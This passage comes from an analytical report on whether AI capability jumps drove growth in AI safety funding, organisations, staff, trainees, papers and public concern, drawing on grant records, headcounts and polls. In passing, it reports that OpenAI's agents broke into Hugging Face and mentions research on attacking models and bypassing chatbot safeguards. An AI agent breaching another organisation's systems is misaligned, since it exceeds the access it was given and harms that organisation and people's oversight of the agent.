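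Comparing the public database's figure for 2022 with the funder's announced figure for 2025 shows an enormous jump, but much of it comes from the change of definition. Missing data can also make giving appear to fall. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, by Jacco, first reported a steady decline since 2022 in giving by Open Philanthropy and funders with similar priorities. Jacco withdrew that conclusion after readers supplied better data and warned that the database might lack up to half of Open Philanthropy's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks.

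### Cryptocurrency, FTX and company grants

The largest gift on record in 2021 was cryptocurrency worth $665 million, given to the Future of Life Institute. It was about twice what Open Philanthropy had ever given to AI safety, but it has almost no effect on most charts of AI safety funding. The *Overview* leaves it out of its chart, which makes sense if the aim is to measure what researchers received, since one estimate put the institute's AI safety grants in 2024 at only $5 million. MIRI also received two cryptocurrency gifts in 2021, worth $15.6 million and $4 million. All three gifts came within eighteen months of GPT-3's release, but also during the cryptocurrency boom that increased Tallinn's grants.

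FTX money rose and fell with the same market. The *Overview* estimates that the exchange's Future Fund gave AI safety about $32 million between February and August 2022, although the 2026 dataset links only $18.7 million to named recipients. In those six months, the fund promised roughly half as much as Open Philanthropy's technical grants for all of 2022. After the bankruptcy, many recipients had to return money received after 11 August.

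SFF is the charity most likely to have responded to ChatGPT. Its grants across all causes rose from $18 million in 2022 to $42 million in 2023, and about $30 million of the 2023 total went to AI safety. Grants fell to $24 million in 2024, so if the rise was a response to ChatGPT, it was brief. But SFF may have given more because FTX had collapsed, and Tallinn's cryptocurrency wealth and earlier pledge would have supported larger grants in any case. SFF's grants rose again in 2025, when it gave about $34 million to 89 organisations, 86% of it for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

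The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller donor, gave about $4.3 million to AI safety in 2023. Its typical grant in the field is about $25,000. Much of the fund's own money comes from Open Philanthropy, so adding up both donors' grants would count some of it twice.

AI companies began to fund outside research after ChatGPT and GPT-4. In October 2023, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, announced a $10 million safety fund. OpenAI announced $10 million in grants of its own that December. Neither programme existed before the shocks, and wealth from shares or cryptocurrency doesn't explain them, so they are stronger evidence of a response to the shocks than most charitable grants are. But both programmes were small and slow. The Forum's fund made grants of $4 million in November 2024 and $5.2 million in December 2025, more than two years after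 the announcement.

Companies spend more on their own safety teams. The *Overview* estimated this spending at $32 million a year for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the smaller firm Conjecture, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It multiplied guesses at team size by salaries, then doubled the result to cover offices and computing. This probably underestimates the cost of computing.

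### The surge of 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety grants more than tripled in 2025, from $46 million to $157 million. That increase made up about three-fifths of the growth in its total AI safety giving, which rose from $168 million to $351 million. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August.

Some of the individual grants are larger than a whole year of technical giving used to be:

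- $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving and the charity's largest AI safety grant so far.
- More than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research.
- $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.
- $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute, approved 12 days after the first conversation.

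These are commitments, and the field will take years to spend them. The grants to Redwood and Epoch add $138 million to the 2026 total, but come to about $58 million a year when spread evenly over their terms. Researchers will therefore have much less than an extra billion dollars to spend this year. If new commitments fall in 2027, the drop will look like a collapse even though many organisations will still be growing on money promised in 2026.

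The head of the charity's AI safety and biosecurity grants gave two main reasons for the hurry. The first was that many experts now expect AI that transforms society to arrive sooner than they previously thought, perhaps within a few years. The grantmaker shared that view, largely because of rapid progress in capabilities, the rise of AI agents that write code, AI companies' growing revenue and daily experience with the tools. The second reason was the prospect of new donors. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive now prepares them to use more donations later.

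These reasons concern a long run of improvement rather than any single release. Berger describes the same trend in the March letter, and admits to having expected a slowdown year after year and having been wrong each time. The letter also says that by early 2025, better models had made safety experiments more productive, so money and people had replaced a lack of good ideas as the main limits. As described earlier, a new model gives researchers something to study, and this effect reached the budget about two years after ChatGPT.

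The timing within 2026 is more consistent with a shock having raised giving. In March, Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but by September it was on course to nearly triple. Between those months, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, OpenAI announced its first famous mathematical result in May, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. But the charity had also spent the spring redesigning how it approves grants. A typical grant now needs the agreement of the grantmaker who investigated it and one other person, and investigations are shorter. The simpler procedure would have raised the total even without these events.

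The charity's other programmes provide a rough comparison. If alarm about AI alone drove the surge, giving to other causes should have grown much less. Biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, a slightly larger proportional increase than for AI safety grants, and had passed $150 million by about September 2026. The charity also planned significant increases for global health and farm animals. Biosecurity is an imperfect comparison because progress in AI makes some people more worried about engineered diseases, but it doesn't make them more worried about malaria or battery cages. Some of the growth clearly reflects donors who want to give more to every cause. Even so, AI safety grants grew much faster than the charity's total giving, which rose by over 50% in 2025.

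Other donors are expanding too. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025 and is on course for about $350 million in 2026 if the second half of the year matches the first. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss charity, plans to increase its funding from about $30 million to $100 million. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, may give about $250 million for what it calls AI resilience, which also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Adding Coefficient Giving's $1 billion brings the total to about $1.7 billion, though some grants may be counted by more than one donor.

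### Money from AI shares

Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, the equivalent of four or five Gates Foundations. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that this projection depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public, which both companies were still planning as of September 2026. Much of the money would go to causes other than AI, but if AI safety received even 5%, it would get $2 billion a year, twice what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

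Like Tallinn's gains from AI companies, this money would count as an effect of capability growth. It would also make the field's income rise and fall with AI share prices, as Open Philanthropy's plans changed with the stock market in 2022. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies would come to depend on those companies' valuations. That would be uncomfortable for groups such as Redwood, which helped to investigate OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face breach.

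Coefficient Giving is already enlarging organisations so that they can absorb the later gifts, so part of the 2026 surge is a response to money that hasn't arrived. If the listings go worse than expected, some of those organisations will have hired staff in expectation of gifts that don't come.

### Safety's share of AI investment

Investors put about $5 billion into AI startups in 2016, and the sum had been growing by around 50% a year, according to provisional figures from AI Impacts. Farquhar's figure for safety funding, $6.56 million, was 0.13% of the amount invested in startups.

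If investment had kept growing at exactly 50% a year, it would have reached about $128 billion in 2024 and $288 billion in 2026. The $111 million that the main funders gave in 2024 would be 0.09% of that year's investment, a smaller share than in 2016. That total includes $63.6 million from Coefficient Giving, based on public records. Using Coefficient Giving's wider figure of $168 million raises the total to $216 million and the share to 0.17%, which is larger than in 2016.

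The rise since then is harder to explain away. A billion dollars from Coefficient Giving alone would be 0.35% of $288 billion. Investment in AI startups would have to exceed $760 billion in 2026 for that billion to be a smaller share than safety funding was in 2016. This comparison overstates safety's gain, though, because it sets multi-year promises against Farquhar's one year of spending and leaves out what large technology companies spend on data centres from their own profits.

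In absolute terms, ChatGPT brought in far more money from investors in AI than from donors to AI safety. Microsoft's agreement in 2023 to invest $10 billion in OpenAI was worth more than 200 times the $46 million that Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety that year.

### Did donors build the field?

Some critics think donors explain the growth of AI safety better than capability shocks do. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, argues that a few very rich donors built the field by paying for its research groups, training schemes and campaigns. On this view, ChatGPT drew public attention to a movement those donors had already created.

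The funders' own history suggests that public events did not control the money. Coefficient Giving says it "jumpstarted the field" from 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. In 2019, it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. MATS had five fellows in its first cohort and now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 each. It needed years of support before it could take advantage of a rush of applicants. The concentration of money in 2024, when one donor supplied more than half, also supports this view. Technical grants fell after ChatGPT's release, whereas 2023 should have been a record year if public events controlled the money.

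Donors were still influenced by what AI could do. MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute together spent $1.75 million in 2014, before Open Philanthropy made any AI grants. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky justified its AI programme by pointing to the speed and unpredictability of progress in the field. Berger attributes the slow years to the charity's failure to keep up with how much the models had improved, and the fast years to its catching up. The same donors would be unlikely to be committing a billion dollars in 2026 if language models had stalled at the level of GPT-3.

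Donors seem to have regulated how much events in AI affected the field's funding. They decided how much money reached the field and when, and the largest donor let little through in 2023. Their decisions depended on hiring, share prices and their opinion of earlier grants, so the yearly totals are weak evidence of the effect of any one release. Several years of AI progress still influenced their giving. The evidence for this is donors' own account of why they gave, and they want to appear both far-sighted and responsive. But that account fits the timing of the technical grants better than either ChatGPT's release or donors' wealth does alone.

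## What counts of staff, organisations, trainees and papers show

The number of technical AI safety researchers roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, even though Open Philanthropy's technical grants stayed below their 2022 level until 2025. The number of people working on policy seems to have grown about fivefold. Both figures come from Stephen McAleese, who counted the people in the field in 2022 and again in September 2025. His counts are the closest thing the field has to a census, but they contain so many errors that organisations' founding dates are more informative than the staff totals.

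### Two headcounts, three years apart

McAleese estimates the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at every AI safety organisation he can find and adds them up. His 2022 totals were about 300 technical researchers and 100 people in policy, governance and other non-technical work. His 2025 totals were about 600 and 500. Growth therefore averaged 26% a year for technical staff, 71% for non-technical staff and 40% for the whole field.

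For the second count, McAleese used web searches and an AI research tool to find organisations. He then looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made an intuitive guess at the number of staff. Some of the guesses are far from accurate. His list gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI 10 technical staff, whereas someone who works there estimated 18. It gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers, but one reader thought there were more than 40. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. Many Chinese groups are missing, including some that describe their work as AI safety.

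The counts probably miss the most people in universities and large companies, where many work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation. In *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, a forum thread about the first count, McAleese suspected that safety research in universities had grown faster than the new organisations had. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, a wiki, reports that the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks.

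The policy figures have the opposite problem. The 2025 list counts 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where a staff member thought perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant. McAleese's 2022 figure for the centre was 4 or 5. His figure for Georgetown's CSET went from about 10 to 20. Those two changes would add about 30 people to the count even if neither centre had hired anyone.

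Splitting the 2025 policy total by the age of each organisation helps separate real growth from looser counting. Organisations that already existed in 2022 account for 294 of the 489 FTEs on the list, almost three times the number McAleese counted across the whole policy field that year. They may have grown, but he must also have counted them more generously in 2025. The other 195 FTEs are at organisations founded in 2023 or later, so looser counting of old centres can't explain them. Of these, 85 are at three government bodies: the British and American AI institutes and the European AI Office.

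The staff totals for the years between the two counts are much less reliable, because McAleese gives each organisation its current size in every year since it started. His list therefore shows Google DeepMind with 30 safety researchers in 2010, when it was a new start-up. The list implies a total of 108 technical staff in 2016, while his earlier work put the number below 50. McAleese accepts that the early figures are too high.

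This shortcut also hides any hiring that a capability shock set off. If Anthropic took on 30 safety researchers in the year after ChatGPT, McAleese's chart would place all 30 in 2021, when the company began. The 21% annual growth in technical staff on the chart therefore mostly reflects when organisations started rather than when they hired.

### When the organisations started

McAleese's lists give each organisation's starting year. The table counts these organisations, with the duplicate entry for Apart Research removed. It stops at 2024 because the 2025 count ended in September and probably missed many of that year's new organisations.

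| Year | New technical organisations | New policy and other non-technical organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2 | 4 |
| 2019 | 0 | 3 |
| 2020 | 3 | 2 |
| 2021 | 9 | 2 |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 |
| 2023 | 10 | 7 |
| 2024 | 15 | 11 |

The surge in technical organisations began well before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Nearly all of that year's new organisations started before the release, and fewer technical organisations started in 2023 than in 2022. By contrast, two to four policy organisations started each year until 2022, and the number rose to seven and then eleven in the next two years.

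In 2023 and 2024, 25 technical and 18 policy organisations started. How far this exceeds the earlier trend depends on what that trend was, so the next table compares these counts with three guesses at how many would have started without ChatGPT.

| Assumption for 2023 and 2024 | Technical: expected | Technical: excess | Policy: expected | Policy: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average rate of 2018–2022 continues | 11 | +14 | 6 | +12 |
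| The average rate of 2021–2022 continues | 23 | +2 | 6 | +12 |
| A straight line through 2018–2022 continues | 34 | −9 | 5 | +13 |

It is unclear whether ChatGPT increased or decreased the number of new technical organisations. If the boom of 2021 and 2022 would have ended anyway, 14 more started than would have without ChatGPT, but if the boom would have kept accelerating, nine fewer did. For policy organisations, about 12 more started than expected under every assumption. If the 33 policy organisations of these seven years had started at a steady rate, the chance of 18 or more starting in the last two years would be only about 1 in 650.

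Some of the 18 policy organisations are doubtful cases. MIRI appears as a new policy organisation in 2024 only because it moved from technical research into policy. The three government bodies needed political decisions as well as willing founders. Without these four, 14 remain, still eight more than the six that the old rate would have produced.

The lists are also biased towards recent years, because an organisation that opened in 2018 and closed in 2021 would be easy to miss in 2025. McAleese's policy list includes no closed organisations. But if the earlier rate had been nine a year, he would have missed 30 policy organisations that started between 2018 and 2022, twice as many as he found. That is hard to believe in a field where most people knew one another.

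The extra policy organisations account for a modest number of staff. The typical policy organisation from 2023 or 2024 has 5 FTEs, and the average is about 10 because the European AI Office alone has 50. Twelve extra organisations would therefore mean roughly 60 to 120 jobs, some of which went to people who already worked in the field.

The surge in new technical organisations in 2021 and 2022 followed GPT-3, but it also coincided with the cryptocurrency boom and FTX's brief period of giving, and the slower year of 2023 followed FTX's collapse. Technical organisations depended heavily on charitable money, so their starting dates fit changes in funding at least as well as they fit the release of new models. Funding is a weaker explanation for the policy organisations. Open Philanthropy's governance grants rose in 2022 and 2023, but the 2023 increase of about $8 million could hardly have paid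 for all of these organisations, least of all the government institutes.

Organisations that opened after ChatGPT often grew out of older organisations or programmes. METR, which tests what AI models can do, appears in the 2023 group, but it began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, another testing organisation from 2023, as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the MATS training programme. ChatGPT may have made it easier for such teams to raise money or find clients, but their founders had entered the field earlier.

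### Why the missed forecast doesn't measure ChatGPT's effect

In 2022, before ChatGPT's release, McAleese fitted a growth curve to his data that predicted 484 technical FTEs in 2025. He later counted 620, or 604 after corrections. ChatGPT may explain some of the original gap of 136 FTEs, but the gap alone doesn't show how much.

Most or all of that gap arises because the curve was already too low in 2022. The curve grew by 28% a year, so its value of 484 in 2025 implies about 231 in 2022 (484 ÷ 1.28³), but McAleese's own count for 2022 was about 300. Applying the same growth rate to that count gives 629 for 2025 (300 × 1.28³), slightly more than he found. Measured this way, technical staff grew after ChatGPT at almost exactly the same rate as before.

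The match is less reassuring because the two counts cover different sets of organisations. McAleese listed 20 technical organisations in the first count, but the second includes 39 that had started by 2022. Some of the staff at the added organisations were probably in the first count anyway, since it included about 80 independent researchers and academics as a separate group. If he had used the longer list in 2022, the starting figure would have been higher and the growth since then lower. One reader noticed that his revisions had always been upwards and estimated that the 2025 count might still be 50–100% too low.

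Other events between the two counts, such as FTX's collapse and the opening of government institutes, could also have hidden an effect of 100 people in either direction. But the data make it unlikely that ChatGPT quickly multiplied the number of full-time technical researchers at safety organisations.

The field's share of AI staff probably fell over the same period. OpenAI alone grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, an increase more than twice McAleese's estimate of the whole field. Some of those employees work on safety, but most work on other things.

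### Trainees and applicants

Applications to training programmes should respond to a shock sooner than staff numbers do, and MATS has the most useful public record of them. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives the number of people who completed an application for five cohorts:

- Summer 2024: 1,184
- Winter 2024–25: 878
- Summer 2025: 1,454
- Winter 2025–26: 1,296
- Summer 2026: 2,210

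Summer cohorts attract more people than the winter cohorts that follow them, so the fairest comparison is between summers. Summer applications rose by 23% in 2025 and 52% in 2026.

The record figure for 2026 can't be a reaction to Claude Mythos Preview or to that year's mathematical results, because applications closed on 18 January. The earlier figures don't follow the releases closely either. MATS normally takes applications several months before a cohort starts, so the winter 2024–25 round, which attracted the fewest applicants of the five rounds, probably took place around the preview of o1. The summer 2025 round probably came soon after DeepSeek R1 and grew less than the one a year later. If these releases prompted people to apply, the effect was too small to see against the programme's growth.

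The two rounds that would be most useful are missing. Applications for the summer 2023 MATS round opened on 8 April, 25 days after GPT-4 came out, and closed on 7 May. MATS advertised more widely that spring, including on a popular YouTube channel about AI safety, but during the round its staff had not yet seen a massive influx from the new advertising. They didn't say how many people applied by other routes.

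The summer 2022 cohort, the first with open applications, had about 31 fellows and accepted a third of those who applied, which implies roughly 95 applicants. Two years later there were 1,184, about twelve times as many. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both released within those two years. Applications to the summer cohorts then grew much more slowly, by about 37% a year between 2024 and 2026. A rush of recruits brought by ChatGPT would produce this pattern, but so would an unknown programme becoming well known, starting to advertise and offering more places. Without figures from before 2022, there is no way to tell how fast applications would otherwise have grown.

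Application counts also overstate the number of newcomers. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before, which leaves about 1,640 first-timers. AI may also have made applications easier to write, though MATS bans its use in most parts of the form and checks for it.

Since 2022, the number of fellows in a MATS summer cohort has roughly quadrupled, while applications have risen more than twentyfold. The winter 2023–24 cohort had 63 fellows and 20 mentors, according to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Kidd and colleagues, 2024). The summer 2025 cohort had 98 fellows and 57 mentors, according to Longterm Wiki's *MATS ML Alignment Theory Scholars program*. For summer 2026, MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, its largest programme so far.

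The same imbalance appears further along the route to a job. *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay from inside MATS, has applications growing 1.8-fold a year and the number of researchers who go on to work in the field growing 1.25-fold. At those rates, the number of applicants for each new researcher rises by 44% a year. Recent cohort figures support a lower growth rate for applications, but applications would still grow faster than researchers.

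The essay partly blames a choice the field made before ChatGPT. An influential 2022 memo argued against building a mass movement, because too many newcomers would lower the quality of research. Some grantmakers deliberately slowed the growth of new organisations. The shortage of supervisors was a reason for caution, but as a result the public became interested in AI when the field had already decided to grow slowly.

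Training has since expanded greatly. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people are expected to finish research fellowships across the field in 2026, about twice the number of FTEs that McAleese counted in 2025. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Between 15 and 20 of the programmes prepare people for policy work and probably supply a few hundred of the graduates.

The counted organisations can't hire that many people. A field of 1,100 that grows by 25% in a year adds 275 people. If 15% of its staff also leave, as the earlier model assumed, it has to replace 165 people, which brings total hires to about 440. That is at most about a fifth of the year's graduates. MATS says that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety, but it is one of the most selective programmes, and the share is probably lower for shorter or remote courses.

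Hiring managers say they lack experienced people who can work without much supervision and train others. A capability shock can interest a thousand graduates in the field within a few months, but it can't quickly add research leaders with five years' experience. Most of the senior people available in 2023 had joined the field by about 2020. This shortage may be the main reason a large increase in applicants added so few technical staff above the trend.

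The growth after ChatGPT's release is also harder to interpret because some people had trained before it. An alignment course in 2022 received 450 applications and admitted 342 people, 5% of whom already worked on AI safety. At a later follow-up, 37% did, an increase of about 105 people. Many of them would have started those jobs after ChatGPT's release, so a yearly count of staff would include them in the growth that followed. But they had all chosen to study the subject before the release, and 85 of the 105 would probably have entered the field even without the course.

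### Papers before ChatGPT

Research papers cover a wider group of people, including academics whom McAleese's lists miss, and go back further. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) searched three databases of academic work for papers up to 2019 and found a marked increase from 2015. AlphaGo's win came a year later, so it can't have started that rise. Work on AI policy remained negligible until 2018.

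Much of what they counted has little to do with the AI safety field as donors and safety organisations understand it. Research on how to explain a model's decisions contributed most to the growth, and they thought near-term uses such as medicine and transport had encouraged it. Decision trees and fuzzy systems, two older techniques, were among the most common keywords. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) used stricter criteria to select 383 papers, nearly all from peer-reviewed outlets, and found that growth accelerated from 2016. They attribute this partly to the spread of deep learning. Their search ended on 1 November 2023, too soon for many papers prompted by ChatGPT to have appeared.

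Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) reported a broader count by Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory, which included work on bias and other present-day harms. The observatory found that safety papers more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2022, or grew by at least about 32% a year. Nearly all of that growth came before ChatGPT. Safety still made up only 2% of AI research. The observatory counted about 30,000 safety papers over five years, and the few hundred researchers in McAleese's first count could have written only a small part of them.

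Papers and forum posts on alignment, a much narrower subject, rose from fewer than 20 in 2017 to over 400 in 2022. By either definition, the literature was growing quickly before the public took notice.

### Papers after ChatGPT

The clearest sign of a change after ChatGPT comes from *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026). Silva and Oduro collected 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, and used a language model to classify them from their titles and abstracts. They define safety narrowly, as attempts to align, understand or secure highly capable AI systems, and exclude bias, privacy and the general reliability of simpler models.

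| Year | Safety papers | All papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 6,946 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 together | 126 | 16,935 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 160 | 10,736 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 580 | 14,513 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 20,160 | 6.4% |

The sharpest jump came in 2024, over a year after ChatGPT's release. Conference deadlines would lead one to expect a delay of about that length. AAAI and ICLR, two of the large machine learning conferences, closed submissions for their 2023 meetings before ChatGPT was released. NeurIPS, the largest, closed in May 2023, two months after GPT-4 came out. A researcher who changed topic that spring would usually have had nothing to present until 2024. The figure for 2023 therefore mixes work from before and after ChatGPT.

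There were 1,282 safety papers in 2025, far more than earlier growth would predict. If the growth from 2020 to the average of 2021 and 2022 had continued, there would have been about 270. Including 2023 raises the projection to about 450, but probably counts some of ChatGPT's effect as part of the earlier trend. The actual number exceeded these projections by about 800 to 1,000 papers.

Research on AI ethics is a rough comparison, because it appears at the same conferences and ChatGPT also gave it new material. Silva and Oduro found that its share of papers stayed between 5% and 7% throughout. If safety papers had only kept pace with ethics papers, about 130 would have appeared in 2025. So the growth of the conferences and a general increase in concern about AI can't account for the rise in safety papers.

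Relabelling could account for some of the growth. The study counts attacks on language models as safety research but puts similar attacks on image classifiers under reliability. A researcher who spent 2021 fooling image classifiers and 2024 bypassing chatbots' safeguards would enter the safety count while doing much the same kind of work. ChatGPT made language models the centre of AI research, so many researchers must have made that switch. Authors also had more reason to mention safety in their abstracts once it was in fashion, and the language model classified papers from their abstracts alone.

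To exclude papers that mention safety only in passing, Silva and Oduro kept a paper only if safety was at least as important as its other aims. This removed 990 of the 3,172 papers that had passed the first screening. A second language model agreed with 85% of these decisions, though much of that agreement could be due to chance. Misclassified papers affect the exact totals more than the trend, which has the same shape without this filter. Even if half the safety papers of 2025 were relabelled work, the remaining 641 would still exceed both projections.

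Most of the new work deals with the models that ordinary people use. Three topics make up 72% of the safety papers: how models work inside, how to attack them, and how to train them to follow human wishes. Control, deception by models, dangerous capabilities and biological risk account for only 28 papers in six years. The study left out preprints, workshops and company reports, where much of that research appears, so 28 is a poor guide to how much exists. Still, the conferences seem to have gained many more papers on chatbot behaviour than on the disasters that worry safety organisations.

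New models seem to have given these researchers something to study, whether or not they were alarmed. A graduate student can test a chatbot's safeguards because the problem is interesting and a paper on it is likely to get published. In February 2023, Meta released Llama, a language model that researchers could run on their own computers. Llama would have made research on the inner workings of models easier even if the public had ignored ChatGPT.

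Paper counts probably underrepresent company research in the later years. Semafor noted that large technology companies published less after ChatGPT because their findings had become commercially valuable. This would reduce the number of safety papers from companies, but not necessarily the amount of safety research they did.

Conference papers on safety increased about twentyfold between 2021–22 and 2025, while McAleese's count of technical staff doubled. Researchers at safety organisations can't have become ten times as productive, so most of the extra papers must come from people outside those organisations, mainly academics and their students. Academics and students can switch to safety within a few months without a donor creating a job for them. They can also leave as quickly, although safety's share of papers was still rising three years after ChatGPT.

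## What surveys, searches and news coverage show about public attention

Polls show that concern about AI in the United States jumped between December 2022 and August 2023 and has hardly changed since. Much of that concern is about jobs and other everyday matters, and few people mention AI when pollsters ask what the government should work on.

### American concern rose in 2023 and stayed up

The most useful series comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation. Since 2021, it has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The table takes its results from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) and the earlier survey dates from Pew Research Center (2023).

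| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, aged 18–29 | More concerned, aged 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

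Concern was almost flat before it jumped, which makes this series easier to interpret than the ones for money or staff. Had it kept rising by a point a year, it would have been about 39% in the summer of 2023, 13 points below the actual figure. Only two surveys cover the flat period, and the 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" instead of simply AI. But Pew questioned 11,201 people in 2023, so chance can't explain a rise of that size. Alec Tyson of Pew told TechNewsWorld that the rise was "a notable shift in public opinion" for eight months.

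Pew's December 2022 survey began 12 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot was already spreading fast, yet Americans were no more worried than they had been a year earlier. Concern rose at some point in the following months, which included GPT-4's release, two open letters and the start of a Hollywood writers' strike partly about AI. Pew ran no survey between these events, so its figures can't show which mattered most.

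Nationally, the result looks like a step, since concern has stayed between 50% and 52% for three years. The trends differ by age. Among people aged 50 to 64, concern rose by 16 points between 2022 and 2023 but has since fallen by 12, which is closer to a pulse. Among adults under 30, it has risen by another 13 points since 2023. The 2026 survey had only 3,488 participants, so each age group's figure could be off by several points, but probably not by enough to produce both trends.

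People under 30 are also the most likely applicants to AI safety training programmes, so their growing concern could eventually enlarge the field. But their concern seems to be largely about jobs, and someone worried about getting a first job in another field has little reason to apply for a fellowship in alignment research. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next twenty years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Among all adults, it rose from 64% to 71%. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found a faster rise on a similar question without a time limit, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

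### Britain and other countries

The polling company Ipsos has tracked attitudes to products and services that use AI since 2022. Its *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, reports that opinions have changed little since a "sudden movement" between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which it attributes to ChatGPT. The share of people who said these products make them nervous was 52% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), and 50% in 2026, according to Ipsos. International opinion therefore also appears to have shifted suddenly and then changed little.

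People in Asia and Latin America are more likely to feel excited about AI, while those in Europe and North America are more likely to feel nervous. Many people in both groups can use the same chatbots, so a model's abilities alone don't determine how much alarm it causes.

The British public is among the more nervous about AI. The government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation commissioned surveys of 4,320 adults in June and July 2022, before the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and of 4,225 adults in August 2023, after both. The UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI* reports that awareness and understanding of AI increased between the two surveys, and that the share of people who expected it to harm society overall also rose. When asked for a single word about AI, people often chose "scary", "worry" or "unsure". *DSIT survey on public's attitudes to AI reveals 'fears and concerns'*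 (Trendall, 2024) reports that the next survey, of more than 5,000 people, again found public perceptions "dominated by concerns".

British opinion kept getting worse after 2023, whereas the American total levelled off. In Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026), the share of Britons who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026. Excitement dropped 8 points in the last year, to 29%, and 62% of Britons are nervous. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, found that concern about using AI to decide who gets welfare benefits rose from 44% in 2022/23 to 59% in its next survey. People could worry more about this government use of AI without having noticed any new model.

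### Interest in AI and interest in its dangers

Public attention to AI has kept growing since 2023, but people have not become much more worried. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a survey in several countries, found that the share who had heard of at least one of 13 AI tools rose from 78% in 2024 to 90% in 2025, and that weekly use rose from 18% to 34%. In the United States, chatbot use rose from 33% of adults in 2024 to 49% in 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026). Part of that increase may come from a change in the question's wording, since Pew Research Center (2026) notes that it previously asked whether people had ever used a chatbot. Over the same two years, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose by one percentage point.

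Pew's main question also doesn't distinguish between kinds of concern, so a person worried about deepfakes and a person worried about human extinction give the same answer. The British survey of 2023 was more specific. UKAuthority's *Survey shows most people neutral on impacts of AI* reports that 45% feared AI would take people's jobs, 35% that people would lose creativity and problem-solving skills, and 34% that humans would lose control of AI. A third of the public is a large share for a fear that was until recently found mostly in science fiction and a few research groups. But there is little sign that the fear has spread since. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, reviewed several polls and found that about 60% of people expressed concern when asked about losing control of AI, a share that was holding steady.

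News coverage of AI's dangers increased. A study by Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) comes closer to measuring alarm than the sixfold jump in articles after ChatGPT, described earlier, because those articles covered every aspect of AI. According to *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they built an "AI anxiety" index based on how far news outlets present AI as opaque and acting outside human control, and applied it to headlines in major newspapers. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reports that they found more coverage after ChatGPT's launch and more negative sentiment. Both counts appeared in 2024, too early to show whether the alarm in the headlines was temporary or lasting.

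### What search data can show

Search data should be the quickest measure of public attention, but it is easy to misread. Google Trends, the usual source, calculates a term's share of all searches, sets the highest point in the chosen period to 100 and scales the other points to match. It doesn't publish the number of searches.

Suppose a phrase normally accounts for 5 searches in every million and reaches 50 in May 2023. On a chart that ends that year and sets its highest month to 100, the normal months stand at 10. If the phrase then reaches 5,000 in August 2025, a chart that includes that month puts May 2023 at 1 and the normal months near zero. The tenfold rise of 2023 is still in the data but is too small to notice on the chart. The same thing happens when a chart compares a rare phrase with a common one such as "ChatGPT".

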